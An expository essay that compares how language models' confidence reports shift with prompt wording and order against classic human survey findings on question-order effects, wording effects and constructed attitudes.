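# Human framing effects and constructed survey attitudes as a comparison for prompt-dependent confidence in language models

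## Credences, confidence reports and the demand for a stable answer

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Psychologists and survey researchers have long known that the confidence people express depends on how they are asked. Much the same is true of language models, and some observers conclude that these models have no credences at all. Whether that follows depends partly on how we interpret the variation in people's answers.

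Suppose someone asks a language model four times how likely it is that Lisbon gets more rain in a year than London. Asked simply for a percentage, the model answers 60. Asked for the chance that London gets less rain than Lisbon, it answers 50. It answers 35 after two questions about beach holidays in Portugal, and 70 to 80 when it has to pick a band from a list. A person who answered the same four questions weeks apart might well give 65, 60, 40 and "70 to 80". None of the versions contains any information about rainfall. Before asking which of these numbers is the credence, we have to distinguish credences from reports of confidence, which everyday talk treats as the same thing.

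Credences are different from confidence reports. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) define credences as mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence. They doubt that current methods would track a model's credences even if it had some. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* groups credences with belief, disbelief and certainty. A confidence report is what a person or model says or shows when asked how likely something is. It can be a number, a tick on a scale or a refused bet. A report can express a credence accurately, but it can also misstate it, for instance because the speaker is boasting.

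Like confidence reports, bets can fail to match a person's credences. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that there is a sense in which degrees of belief cannot be betting rates, because placing a bet can affect whether the proposition is true. For example, a man may be nearly sure that he will place no bet today, but he would lose a bet on it because placing the bet would make the proposition false.

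Experimenters can give human subjects a financial incentive to report their credences honestly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a payment rule built on the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. Someone who announces the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her credence is p, she expects 1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x² dollars, which is largest when x equals p. With a credence of 0.7, she expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 75 cents from announcing 0.9. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

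### Reading confidence from a language model

A language model takes a prompt and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers derive three kinds of confidence score from this process, and Keeling and Street illustrate all three with the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

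The simplest measure of credence is verbalized confidence. The researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film and takes an output of "75%" as a credence of 0.75.

A second method counts the model's answers and ignores its stated confidence. The researcher asks a hundred times who directed the film. If "David Fincher" comes back 95 times, the estimate is about 0.95; if it comes back 40 times, with Sofia Coppola and Quentin Tarantino sharing the rest, the estimate is 0.40. The count depends on user-chosen settings. One of them, temperature, sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of roughly 0.69 and 0.31 at a temperature of 0.5, so the model looks surer even though nothing inside it has changed. Keeling and Street suggest 1, the usual value in training, as the least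 arbitrary choice. Even then, the method assumes that the spread produced by random draws coincides with the model's uncertainty about the world, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make explicit in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*.

Token confidence is calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling answers. The prompt might be "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?", and the score is the probability of "True". If "True" has 0.6, "False" has 0.2 and other tokens share the remainder, Matta and colleagues would divide 0.6 by 0.8 and get 0.75. For an answer of several tokens, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, which is 0.6 for two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4. Keeling and Street object that these are probabilities of tokens, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely"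 all affirm the same proposition but split the probability between them.

These scores often disagree, though they should roughly agree if they all measured one quantity. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average verbalized confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token confidence on the same items. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares verbalized confidence, agreement among samples, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Across 30 experimental cells, the three did not behave interchangeably. The measures may be faulty, or they may measure different things. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) raises the second possibility by asking whether a stated probability only reports the token probabilities or reflects a richer evaluation of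 how well the answer fits the question.

### Coherence and calibration

Probability judgments are coherent if they follow the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain is incoherent, since the two should sum to 1. Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of claims given that confidence that are true, so about 80 of 100 claims given 0.8 should be true.

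A forecaster can be calibrated or coherent without being both. Matta and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it would also assign 0.6 to each of two incompatible answers to the same question, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Because its scores are all the same, they also can't be used to tell which answers to trust.

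Matta and colleagues also tested coherence on two-step questions. A model that can answer the whole question can also answer the second step when given the answer to the first, so its confidence on the second step should be at least as high. When confidence was measured by agreement among 16 samples, the open model Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was less confident on the second step than on the whole question in 31% of cases. Verbalized confidence broke the rule in only 4.9% of cases, but mainly because nearly all of it was close to certainty, which left little room for one number to exceed another. They allow that the 31% could arise either because the underlying credences are incoherent or because the sampled answers do not reflect them, and the incoherent reports alone do not establish which.

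### Random variation and systematic shifts

The numbers in the rainfall example could differ for two unrelated reasons. One is response instability, where the same question in the same words gets an answer of 58 today and 63 tomorrow. The other is a response effect, a systematic shift caused by the order, wording or format of the question. Order, wording and format are all part of a question's context, which is everything that accompanies the question when someone answers it.

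Repeating a question helps to distinguish random scatter from a response effect. Keeling and Street imagine a hundred trials in which nearly every reported confidence lies between 93% and 97%, and they think it plausible that a person with a fixed credence would also give figures close to it. Scatter like this is compatible with a stable credence, and the average of many answers will be close to the centre of the scatter. Averaging does not remove a response effect, so asking a hundred times after the beach-holiday questions would give a very precise figure of 35, still shifted by those questions.

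Kim and Kang show how much a model's confidence can shift with context when chance plays no part. They took answers that five small open models had given to questions from four datasets, held each answer fixed, and computed its token confidence after different preceding texts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a probability. They drew no new samples for these scores, so asking again would not bring the two figures together. The second context also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the change was more than a general rise in confidence. Kim and Kang conclude that "no context is a neutral token baseline", which means that stripping the prompt down to the question does not reveal a true figure.

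Other results mix the two kinds of variation. Matta and colleagues found that paraphrasing a question moved sampled confidence by 0.163 on average, but they estimated each confidence from 16 draws. If a model's chance of giving some answer stayed fixed at one in two, two batches of 16 draws would differ by 0.14 on average even without a paraphrase. This chance gap is smaller when the model strongly favours one answer, so part of the 0.163 is probably a real response effect, but it is hard to say how much.

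A model's reported probability can also depend on reasoning it happened to produce earlier. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. About half the variance in the probabilities for a case was associated with the piece of reasoning that preceded them. Which reasoning the model produced was a matter of chance, but once written, it pulled all the later answers in its direction.

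Not every change of wording does much. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two equivalent requests for confidence on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, with 100 questions, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. (A correlation would not reveal a wording that raised every score by the same amount.)

### What the demand for stability asks

The demand is that a model should have the same credence in a proposition in every context. Taken literally, this is too strong, because contexts also carry evidence. A credence in rain should rise when the sky darkens. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, give a more careful version, in which a credible answer should stay stable under "content-neutral" changes of context. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that the belief extracted from a model stay the same when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning.

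*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures a separate kind of movement, which occurs in response to other claims. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The belief that Oslo is in Norway is then more fragile, even though it has just as much support on its own. The paper scores a belief by the share of claims the model does not reject under which the belief stays above a threshold, so a belief that does so under 8 of 10 such claims scores 0.8. In 83% of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs with lower scores moved more, on average, when a user challenged them than higher-scoring beliefs of matched probability. A belief that changes in response to a rival claim may be responding to what the model treats as evidence,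 whereas the demand for a stable credence concerns changes that occur without any evidence.

Even in its careful version the demand has three readings, and a model that fails one of them need not fail the others.

On the strictest view, having a credence at all requires stability. Herrmann and Levinstein trace this thought to the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, for whom coherence is a precondition for attributing any beliefs. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a similar behavioural test from Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently outputs it, or text consistent with it, in reply to direct questions. Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence comes in degrees, and that people are not perfectly coherent but are coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. On that view, some instability is compatible with having beliefs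 and a great deal is not, but there is no sharp line between the two.

Stability may instead be a requirement of rationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an introductory text, defines probabilism as the view that rational degrees of belief satisfy the mathematical conditions on a probability measure. Such a measure assigns one number to each proposition, however it is worded. The usual argument is that an agent whose credences change with the wording can be made to lose money. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the claim is true, and an agent values it at 60 cents under one wording of the claim and 40 cents under another. A trader can sell her the ticket for 60 cents and buy it back for 40, so she loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. This is a serious fault, but only an agent with credences can have it.

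The remaining reading concerns measurement. A report is useful only if it depends on what it is supposed to measure and not on the phrasing. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, identifies lies by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, so it tests for beliefs that hold up across related questions. Kim and Kang warn against setting a cut-off for trusting answers in one context and using it in another. Stability also has a practical use, since Wu and colleagues found, across 26 models and six benchmarks, that answers which shifted less under neutral changes of context were more likely to be correct.

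A failed measurement is, by itself, weak evidence about whether there is anything to measure. A bathroom scale reads wrong on a thick carpet, but the person standing on it still has a weight. Smolin and Wilder allow individual reports to be noisy and ask whether one hidden number per case can predict a model's responses to 16 different prompts, which include requests for probabilities, bets and decisions. For the most capable models they tested, it predicted withheld responses well, and a single verbalized probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the number they inferred from all the other responses. For weak models it was a much poorer guide. So some models may be able to meet the measurement demand on some tasks, even where no two reports match exactly.

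People's confidence reports also depend on context, and hardly anyone infers from this that people have no credences. According to the parity argument, if context-dependence does not count against credences in people, it should not count against them in models either.

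## How question order and wording change survey answers

The evidence that people's answers depend on context comes largely from opinion surveys. Researchers test for this with split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of the questionnaire. The halves should hold similar opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the questionnaire caused the difference. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006) contains the data from over 200 such experiments, run in 34 surveys.

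A response effect can come from an earlier question (an order effect), the question's phrasing (a wording effect), or the answers offered (a response-option effect). Response-option effects can come from how many answers there are, which one comes first, or whether "don't know" is included.

Most of these experiments collected opinions, not probabilities. Each respondent normally saw only one version, so the results show a shift in a group's answers but don't show any one person contradicting herself. A researcher can, however, give both versions to the same language model.

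### Even-handedness

In 1948, interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. Of those who heard this question first, 37% said yes, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. When researchers repeated the experiment around 1980, the figures were 55% and 75%, according to Blutner and beim Graben (2014), in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition*. The share saying yes had risen by 18 points when the question about Communist reporters came first, but by only 2 points when it came second.

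The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. Someone who wants to keep Communist reporters out of the United States may not have thought about American reporters in Moscow. Once she has said that Russia should let American reporters in, it seems unfair to keep Communist reporters out.

A 1947 experiment on campaign contributions shows the effect of the norm more clearly. Of the Americans asked about labour unions first, 23% supported contributions by unions and 24% then supported contributions by businesses. Of those asked about businesses first, 14% supported contributions by businesses and 16% then supported contributions by unions. Each half of the sample treated the two groups almost equally, but the level of support depended on which group came first.

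Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, argue that this should happen only if respondents accept the norm, favour one group over the other, and don't think of the norm until they reach the second question. Between 2013 and 2015 they repeated the contributions experiment in ten countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where unions were more popular, support for business contributions rose by 4 to 6 points when that question came second. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, support for union contributions rose by about 5 points when that question came second. Germany, Norway and Sweden had no clear favourite and no reliable effect. The reversal in Denmark and Taiwan is good evidence for the norm, because a general tendency to become more generous as a survey goes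 on would not produce it. Iceland is an exception, because businesses were more popular there but support for their contributions still rose when that question came second. Effects were also no larger among less educated respondents, who might be expected to be slower to think of the norm unprompted.

### Assimilation and contrast

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked half of a sample whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was. The other half answered in the opposite order. Kang (2026) reports in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* that 50% trusted Clinton when his name came first and 57% when it came second. Gore's figure fell from 68% when his name came first to 60% when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but 3 points when each was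 asked about second. The answer to the second question moved toward the answer to the first, which psychologists call assimilation.

Question order can also widen a gap, which is called a contrast effect. When Gallup asked the same question about two Republicans, Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap between them grew from 19 points to 31. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (Moreira and Wichert, 2017) describes both polls and two others, all published by David Moore in 2002.

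| Pair of questions | When asked first | When asked second | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore is honest and trustworthy | 50% / 68% | 57% / 60% | Assimilation |
| Gingrich / Dole is honest and trustworthy | 41% / 60% | 33% / 64% | Contrast |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people / black people dislike white people | 41% / 46% | 53% / 56% | Both rise |
| Pete Rose / Joe Jackson should be eligible for the baseball Hall of Fame | 64% / 45% | 52% / 33% | Both fall |

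Even-handedness could explain the first row but is unlikely to explain the others. The direction of an order effect evidently depends on what the first question brings to mind. This fits the view of the political scientists Zaller and Feldman that people form attitudes when asked about them. It also means that showing order effects is not enough to make a model's answers resemble people's, because a model could match the size of the human effect on every pair of questions and still shift in the opposite direction on most of them.

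### What the respondent thinks the question means

Question order and wording may sometimes change people's answers without changing their opinions. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued that people interpret survey questions by the conventions of ordinary conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had described. One convention is that people don't ask for the same information twice. If you have just told a friend how you are and the friend asks a similar question, you assume it is about something else.

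A 1979 abortion experiment is a standard example of a question-order effect. About 61% of Americans said that abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48% said so if they had just answered a question about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. On the conversational account, respondents who hear only the question about the married woman count a possible defect among her reasons. Those who have already answered the question about defects assume that the researcher now means her other reasons, and fewer of them find those sufficient. On this account, the two groups are answering different questions, so the gap is not evidence that their opinions are unstable.

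Krosnick (1999) gives further examples in *Survey Research*. Respondents sometimes treat a scale from −5 to +5 as running between two opposites and a scale from 0 to 10 as measuring more or less of one thing. They also give more weight to information that comes late in a question, since speakers tend to put background first and the important part last. These are sensible inferences about what a speaker wants to know, but respondents make them even when the researcher did not mean to communicate anything by the numbers or the order.

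The explanation for the well-known abortion result is uncertain. When other researchers asked people to explain their views on the woman who wants no more children, nobody mentioned birth defects. A rival explanation is perceptual contrast. Just as a moderately heavy block feels light after a very heavy one, wanting no more children may seem a weak reason for an abortion after a likely birth defect. But both explanations require people to think the defect a much better reason, and Stark and colleagues found the effect in Denmark, where about nine in ten respondents accepted either reason when it came first. Support for the woman who wants no more children still fell by 10 points there when that question came second. Something else must have caused that drop, and perhaps the drops found elsewhere too.

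### Wording and answer options

Survey respondents are more willing to say that a government should "not allow" something than that it should "forbid" it, although the two mean the same thing. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 75% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said that it should forbid them. Frankovic collects later examples in *Forbid Or Allow?*. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. In an American survey the same year, 19% would forbid marriages between black and white people, while 32% would not allow them.

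Asking whether to "forbid" something rather than whether to "allow" it does not always change the result. In 1989, 34% of Americans said they would forbid a speech by an admitted Communist, and 35% said they would not allow one. Frankovic, who directed surveys for CBS News, considers double-digit differences the exception.

In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz attribute the asymmetry to indifferent people, who want the speeches neither allowed nor forbidden and so answer "no" to both questions. The researcher counts a "no" to "allow" as opposition to the speeches and a "no" to "forbid" as support. If this explained all of Rugg's result, 54% of Americans would have opposed the speeches, 25% would have supported them, and 21% would have been indifferent. People's views would have been the same in both versions, but neither version let indifferent people express their indifference.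 Another possibility is that "forbid" sounds harsher. Holleman (1999) asked whether the asymmetry arises when people locate their attitude or when they match it to one of the options, a distinction close to the one between a credence and a report of it.

Wording effects do not always carry over from one population to another. Schuman and Presser found that using the word "freedom" in a question made Americans more willing to allow a speech against religion. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) found the effect again in the United States but in only four of ten other countries.

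Answer options also affect responses. People asked to agree or disagree tend to agree regardless of the statement's content, which is called acquiescence. When people choose from a printed list of categories, any order effect favours options near the top, while people who hear the list mostly favour the options at the end. Krosnick attributes this to satisficing, or settling for a reasonable answer to save effort. A reader starts at the top and may stop at the first option that seems good enough, whereas a listener has most time to think about the last one. Consistent with this, option-order effects are generally stronger in people who have weaker cognitive skills or are tired. These respondents are saving effort rather than inferring what the researcher means.

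### The QQ equality

Order effects differ in size and direction, but many of them fit one quantitative rule, the QQ ("quantum question") equality. It says that the probability that a respondent's two answers disagree, one "yes" and one "no", is the same whichever question comes first. Write *p*(yes, no) for the share of people who say yes to the first question and no to the second. For questions A and B, the rule is

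*p*(yes, no) + *p*(no, yes) in the order A, B = *p*(yes, no) + *p*(no, yes) in the order B, A.

In the Clinton and Gore poll, 22.1% of respondents trusted exactly one of the two men when the questions were asked in one order, and 22.5% did in the other. These shares differed by only 0.4 points, even though the two men's ratings moved by 7 and 8 points. Probability theory does not require the shares to match, since different people answered in each order. According to Kang, Zheng Wang and colleagues found in 2014 that the corresponding shares were nearly equal across 72 datasets, most from national surveys.

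Wang and Jerome Busemeyer had derived the equality from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement but doesn't require quantum physics in the brain. In its simplest version, a respondent's state of mind is an arrow in a plane, and each question has two perpendicular axes, one for "yes" and one for "no". Answering a question moves the arrow onto the axis for that answer, and the next question starts from there. If the axes of the two questions are at an angle φ to each other, the probability that the second answer differs from the first is sin²φ. This probability doesn't depend on the first answer or on which question came first, so disagreement is equally likely in both orders. A disagreement rate of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

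But a model without quantum mathematics can also satisfy the equality. Kang considers respondents who sometimes repeat their first answer and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. If they repeat themselves 40% of the time, Gore's rating after Clinton would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 68%, or about 61%, and Clinton's after Gore would be 0.4 × 68% + 0.6 × 50%, or about 57%. The actual figures in Gallup's poll were 60% and 57%.

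In this model, the two answers can disagree only in the 60% of cases where the respondent does not repeat her first answer. In those cases, she trusts only Clinton with probability 0.50 × 0.32 and only Gore with probability 0.50 × 0.68, a total of 0.50. The disagreement rate is therefore 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30, whichever name comes first. This is higher than the observed 0.22, probably because the model ignores that people who trust a president also tend to trust his vice president. Kang proves that a mixture of different groups satisfies the equality if each group does and the mix is the same in both orders, so a more realistic population can satisfy it too.

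Repetition fails as a general theory of human order effects. It always pulls the second answer toward the first, so it cannot explain why Gingrich's rating fell after a question about the more trusted Dole. It also predicts larger order effects when the two first-position ratings are further apart, but Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the two in the human data. The equality describes a pattern in how groups of people respond and doesn't establish how any individual arrives at an answer.

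### The same tests on language models

Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison with language models in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* They gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions whose differences included changes known to sway people. According to the summary by Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the models generally did not reproduce the human patterns. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs people prefer, made models less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that don't.

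Changing the order of answer options gives a more consistent result. Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on items from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, using ten kinds of alteration in 334,800 simulated interviews. Kang reports that almost all the models favoured options that came later in the list. People also do this when an interviewer reads categories aloud, but prompts are written, and people who read a list favour the earlier options if they favour any. For rating scales, the few studies in which interviewers read the options aloud also found a preference for the earlier ones. Whether the models' bias counts as human-like therefore depends on the survey format used for comparison, and for written questions it runs in the opposite direction to people's.

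In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) objects to how Tjuatja and colleagues worded their acquiescence questions, because added phrases like "wouldn't you say" make it unclear what "yes" means. Braun instead asked five models classification questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording each question in five ways. One version offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed.

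In English, the models rejected "valid" more often when the choice between two labels became a yes/no question, the opposite of acquiescence in people. Answers equivalent to the second label rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. GPT-4o, for instance, chose the second label 1,265 times but answered "no" to the equivalent yes/no questions 2,145 times. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern across models.

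Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The evidence is weaker for the case where "no" means agreement. When the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o had picked the first label 2,129 times in the two-label version, so a consistent respondent would have answered "no" to the "disagree" version 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times. Braun counts this as an increase in "no" because he compares it with the 1,265 choices of the *second* label. Compared with consistent answers, all five models said "no" too rarely here. The English counts do show a shift toward rejecting the statement under both wordings. Part of that shift could come from the two-label version, which always named the same label first and may have made it more attractive.

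Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models on questions with a logically correct answer, such as whether someone who is probably going to be at a party might be there. Most models favored either "yes" or "no" regardless of the logic, though which one varied by model. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was right or on questions where "no" was right, whichever was lower, and only 9 models did better than chance. Replacing a negative adjective such as "incorrect" with "not correct" changed accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points. This resembles the forbid/allow asymmetry, in which two supposedly equivalent negatives also get different answers, but here indifference doesn't justify the inconsistency because the questions have a correct answer.

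The most direct comparison for question order is Kang's test of the QQ equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The test used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. Kang asked the first question and recorded the model's probabilities for its two possible answers. He then put each answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question, and recorded the probabilities again. He did this for both question orders and calculated the probability of every combination of answers. For most pairs the model had to answer A or B, so he also repeated the test with the meanings of the letters swapped.

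In 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the points where Kang measured it, so these probabilities are a poor stand-in for the spread of opinion in a human sample. Asking the model to answer as an average American adult of the survey year did little to change this, as 7 of the 8 pairs tested that way were still near-deterministic.

Kang counted a pair of questions as satisfying the equality if the disagreement rate differed by at most 0.02 between the two orders. Five pairs satisfied it and 13 violated it. Satisfying the equality can mean very little, because it can hold despite a large order effect. In one such pair, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.39 and "no" to both with probability 0.61. With the order reversed, it always answered "no" to both. The probability of "yes" to each question fell by 39 percentage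 points, but the equality held exactly because the two answers never disagreed in either order.

The Clinton and Gore questions were among the violations. The disagreement rate differed between the two question orders by −0.56 with one assignment of letters and by +0.92 with the letters swapped. Averaged over both assignments, the ratings of the two men moved by 28 and 46 points depending on position, compared with 7 and 8 points among the Gallup respondents. The model is sensitive to question order, but swapping two arbitrary letters can reverse the sign of the result, so it makes little sense to ask whether the effect runs in the same direction as in people.

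## Attitudes put together at the moment of asking

Panel surveys ask the same people the same questions more than once, so unlike split-ballot experiments, they can show one person changing her answer. In January and June 1980, the American National Election Studies asked a panel whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should provide fewer services to save money. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so even if their June answers had been unrelated to their January ones.

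On Russia, about 13% of the panel switched sides. The remaining changes were moves into or out of the middle position or "unsure". Two interviews can't rule out that some of these people had good reason to change their minds. But panels with three or five interviews suggest that nearly all such movement is random response instability rather than a change of opinion.

### Converse's non-attitudes

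One explanation is that many respondents have no opinion to report and answer out of politeness. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) studied a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had all answered by tossing a coin.

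Converse learned more from the timing of the changes than from their number. If opinions drift gradually, a person's second answer should predict her third better than her first answer does, because she has had less time to drift. But the first answer predicted the third just as well. The only plausible explanation Converse could find was that some respondents have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and the other 70% toss coins, all of the first group and half of the second will take the same side twice, which is 30% + 35% = 65%, or 13 in 20.

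This "black and white" model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. He tested this question first because it was remote from most people's lives and nothing in the news was likely to change the minds of those who understood it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed sides on them. His evidence for random answering is therefore strong on one unusually abstract question, and he relied on analogy for the rest.

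Converse also considered whether the instability came from bad questions. Respondents who had brought up a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers to questions about it, so the questions seemed to work for people who cared. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that nearly everyone has a stable attitude and that vague questions obscure it. Converse inferred missing attitudes from unstable answers, just as some observers now infer missing credences from language models' unstable confidence reports.

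### A store of considerations

A person can also give unstable answers because she has too many opinions on a subject. In *What's Fair?* (1981), a study based on long interviews with 28 people, Jennifer Hochschild describes Vincent Sartori, who could not decide whether the government should guarantee people an income. He thought that most of the rich did not deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. A survey question would have forced him to pick between these views.

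Zaller and Feldman think that most people are like Sartori on most issues. Their theory has three axioms:

1. Ambivalence: most people have considerations on both sides of most issues. A consideration is a reason that inclines a person toward one side.
2. Response: people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that are salient to them at that moment.
3. Accessibility: chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, and those that a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to do so.

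The result is a constructed attitude, which the respondent puts together when she hears the question instead of retrieving it ready-made from memory.

Suppose Ruth has six considerations about whether the government should spend more on services. In the table, a positive number inclines her toward more spending and a negative number toward less. (The axioms don't mention strengths, but using them here avoids ties.)

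| Ruth's considerations | Strength |
|---|---|
| The local school is short of teachers | +3 |
| The hospital has long waiting lists | +1 |
| The roads are full of holes | +1 |
| Taxes are too high | −2 |
| Officials waste money | −2 |
| People should look after themselves | −2 |

When an interviewer asks about spending, two of her six considerations come to mind and Ruth averages them. On Monday she thinks of the roads and of taxes, which average −0.5, so she favours less spending. On Friday the interviewer asks about schools first, so she thinks of the school and of taxes, which average +0.5, and she favours more spending. She learned nothing between Monday and Friday, and all six considerations have not changed in strength.

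Six considerations make 15 pairs, and 6 of those pairs lead Ruth to favour more spending. If all the pairs are equally likely, she will favour it 40% of the time. The school comes up in a third of the pairs. If the earlier question doubles the school's chance of coming to mind, to two in three, she will favour more spending 70% of the time. If she consulted all six considerations every time, their average would be just below zero and she would always favour less spending.

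Response instability therefore comes from chance differences in what Ruth thinks of, and response effects come from what the questionnaire has just made her think of. In the 1948 experiment on Communist reporters, for example, the question about American reporters would have brought fairness to mind. The theory also predicts that people who follow politics closely should give more stable answers, because they average over more considerations. Early research did not find this, but two later studies did, one by Feldman and one by Zaller, using tests of political knowledge to identify well-informed people.

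### What people said they were thinking

To study considerations directly, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 pilot study. Interviewers telephoned 457 Americans in May and 360 in June, and asked about guaranteed jobs and living standards, the level of government services, and aid to black Americans. Half of the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds (the retrospective probe). The other half heard the question and had to say what its main phrases, such as "letting each person get ahead on their own", brought to mind before they answered (the stop-and-think probe). Coders recorded which side each remark favoured. When two coders worked on the same interview, they differed in 10% to 15% of cases.

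Over the two interviews, 63% to 71% of the stop-and-think group made remarks on both sides, depending on the issue, compared with 26% to 42% of the retrospective group. Counting remarks such as "that's a tough question" and single remarks that acknowledged both sides raises the share showing some ambivalence to roughly 75% of the first group and 36% to 48% of the second. These figures support the first axiom, but they may overstate how torn people were. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), an earlier report on the same data, acknowledges that the study cannot distinguish people with a deep conflict from people who mention several ideas because an interviewer invited them to talk.

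The correlation between the balance of a person's remarks and their answer in the same interview averaged about 0.70 with the retrospective probe and 0.40 with the stop-and-think probe. With both interviews combined, the averages were about 0.80 and 0.50.

One respondent, a teacher, emphatically favoured more government services in May, saying that the country had an educational crisis and that cuts would take money from schools that already had too little. In June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention education. Zaller and Feldman suggest that the teacher answered the same question as if it were about two different subjects.

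Not all of their other cases follow this pattern. One woman gave much the same reasons in both interviews, the work ethic on one side and helping people on the other, but switched from opposing job guarantees to supporting them. One man opposed the guarantees both times, but in May he also spoke of a duty to help the needy, while in June he gave only reasons against. His answer stayed the same although the thoughts behind it had changed, so a stable answer does not prove that a person has a settled attitude.

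If considerations determine answers, people whose considerations all point the same way should rarely switch. In the retrospective group, people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both interviews 87% to 96% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly divided repeated their answer 50% to 59% of the time, which is close to chance, though there were only 7 to 11 of them per issue. Zaller and Feldman attribute the smaller differences in the stop-and-think group to coding errors.

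That measure counts remarks from both interviews. When Zaller and Feldman counted remarks from only one, conflict barely predicted who would switch. The teacher expressed no doubt in either interview. Perhaps once the teacher started thinking about schools in May, bloated government did not come to mind, and the reverse happened in June. If so, people can be ambivalent without noticing it, and asking them whether they are torn will miss much of the conflict that makes their answers unstable.

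### Remembered verdicts and invented reasons

People may answer with a judgment they formed earlier instead of constructing one when asked. A voter may like a candidate after watching a debate and, a month later, remember that she likes him but not why. In *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, Hastie and Park (1986) distinguish on-line judgments, which people form as they receive information, from memory-based judgments, which they form later from what they can recall. Milton Lodge and colleagues applied the idea to political candidates. People can retrieve an old judgment without remembering the reasons for it, and in some experiments the thoughts people reported had no correlation, or even a negative one, with their judgments.

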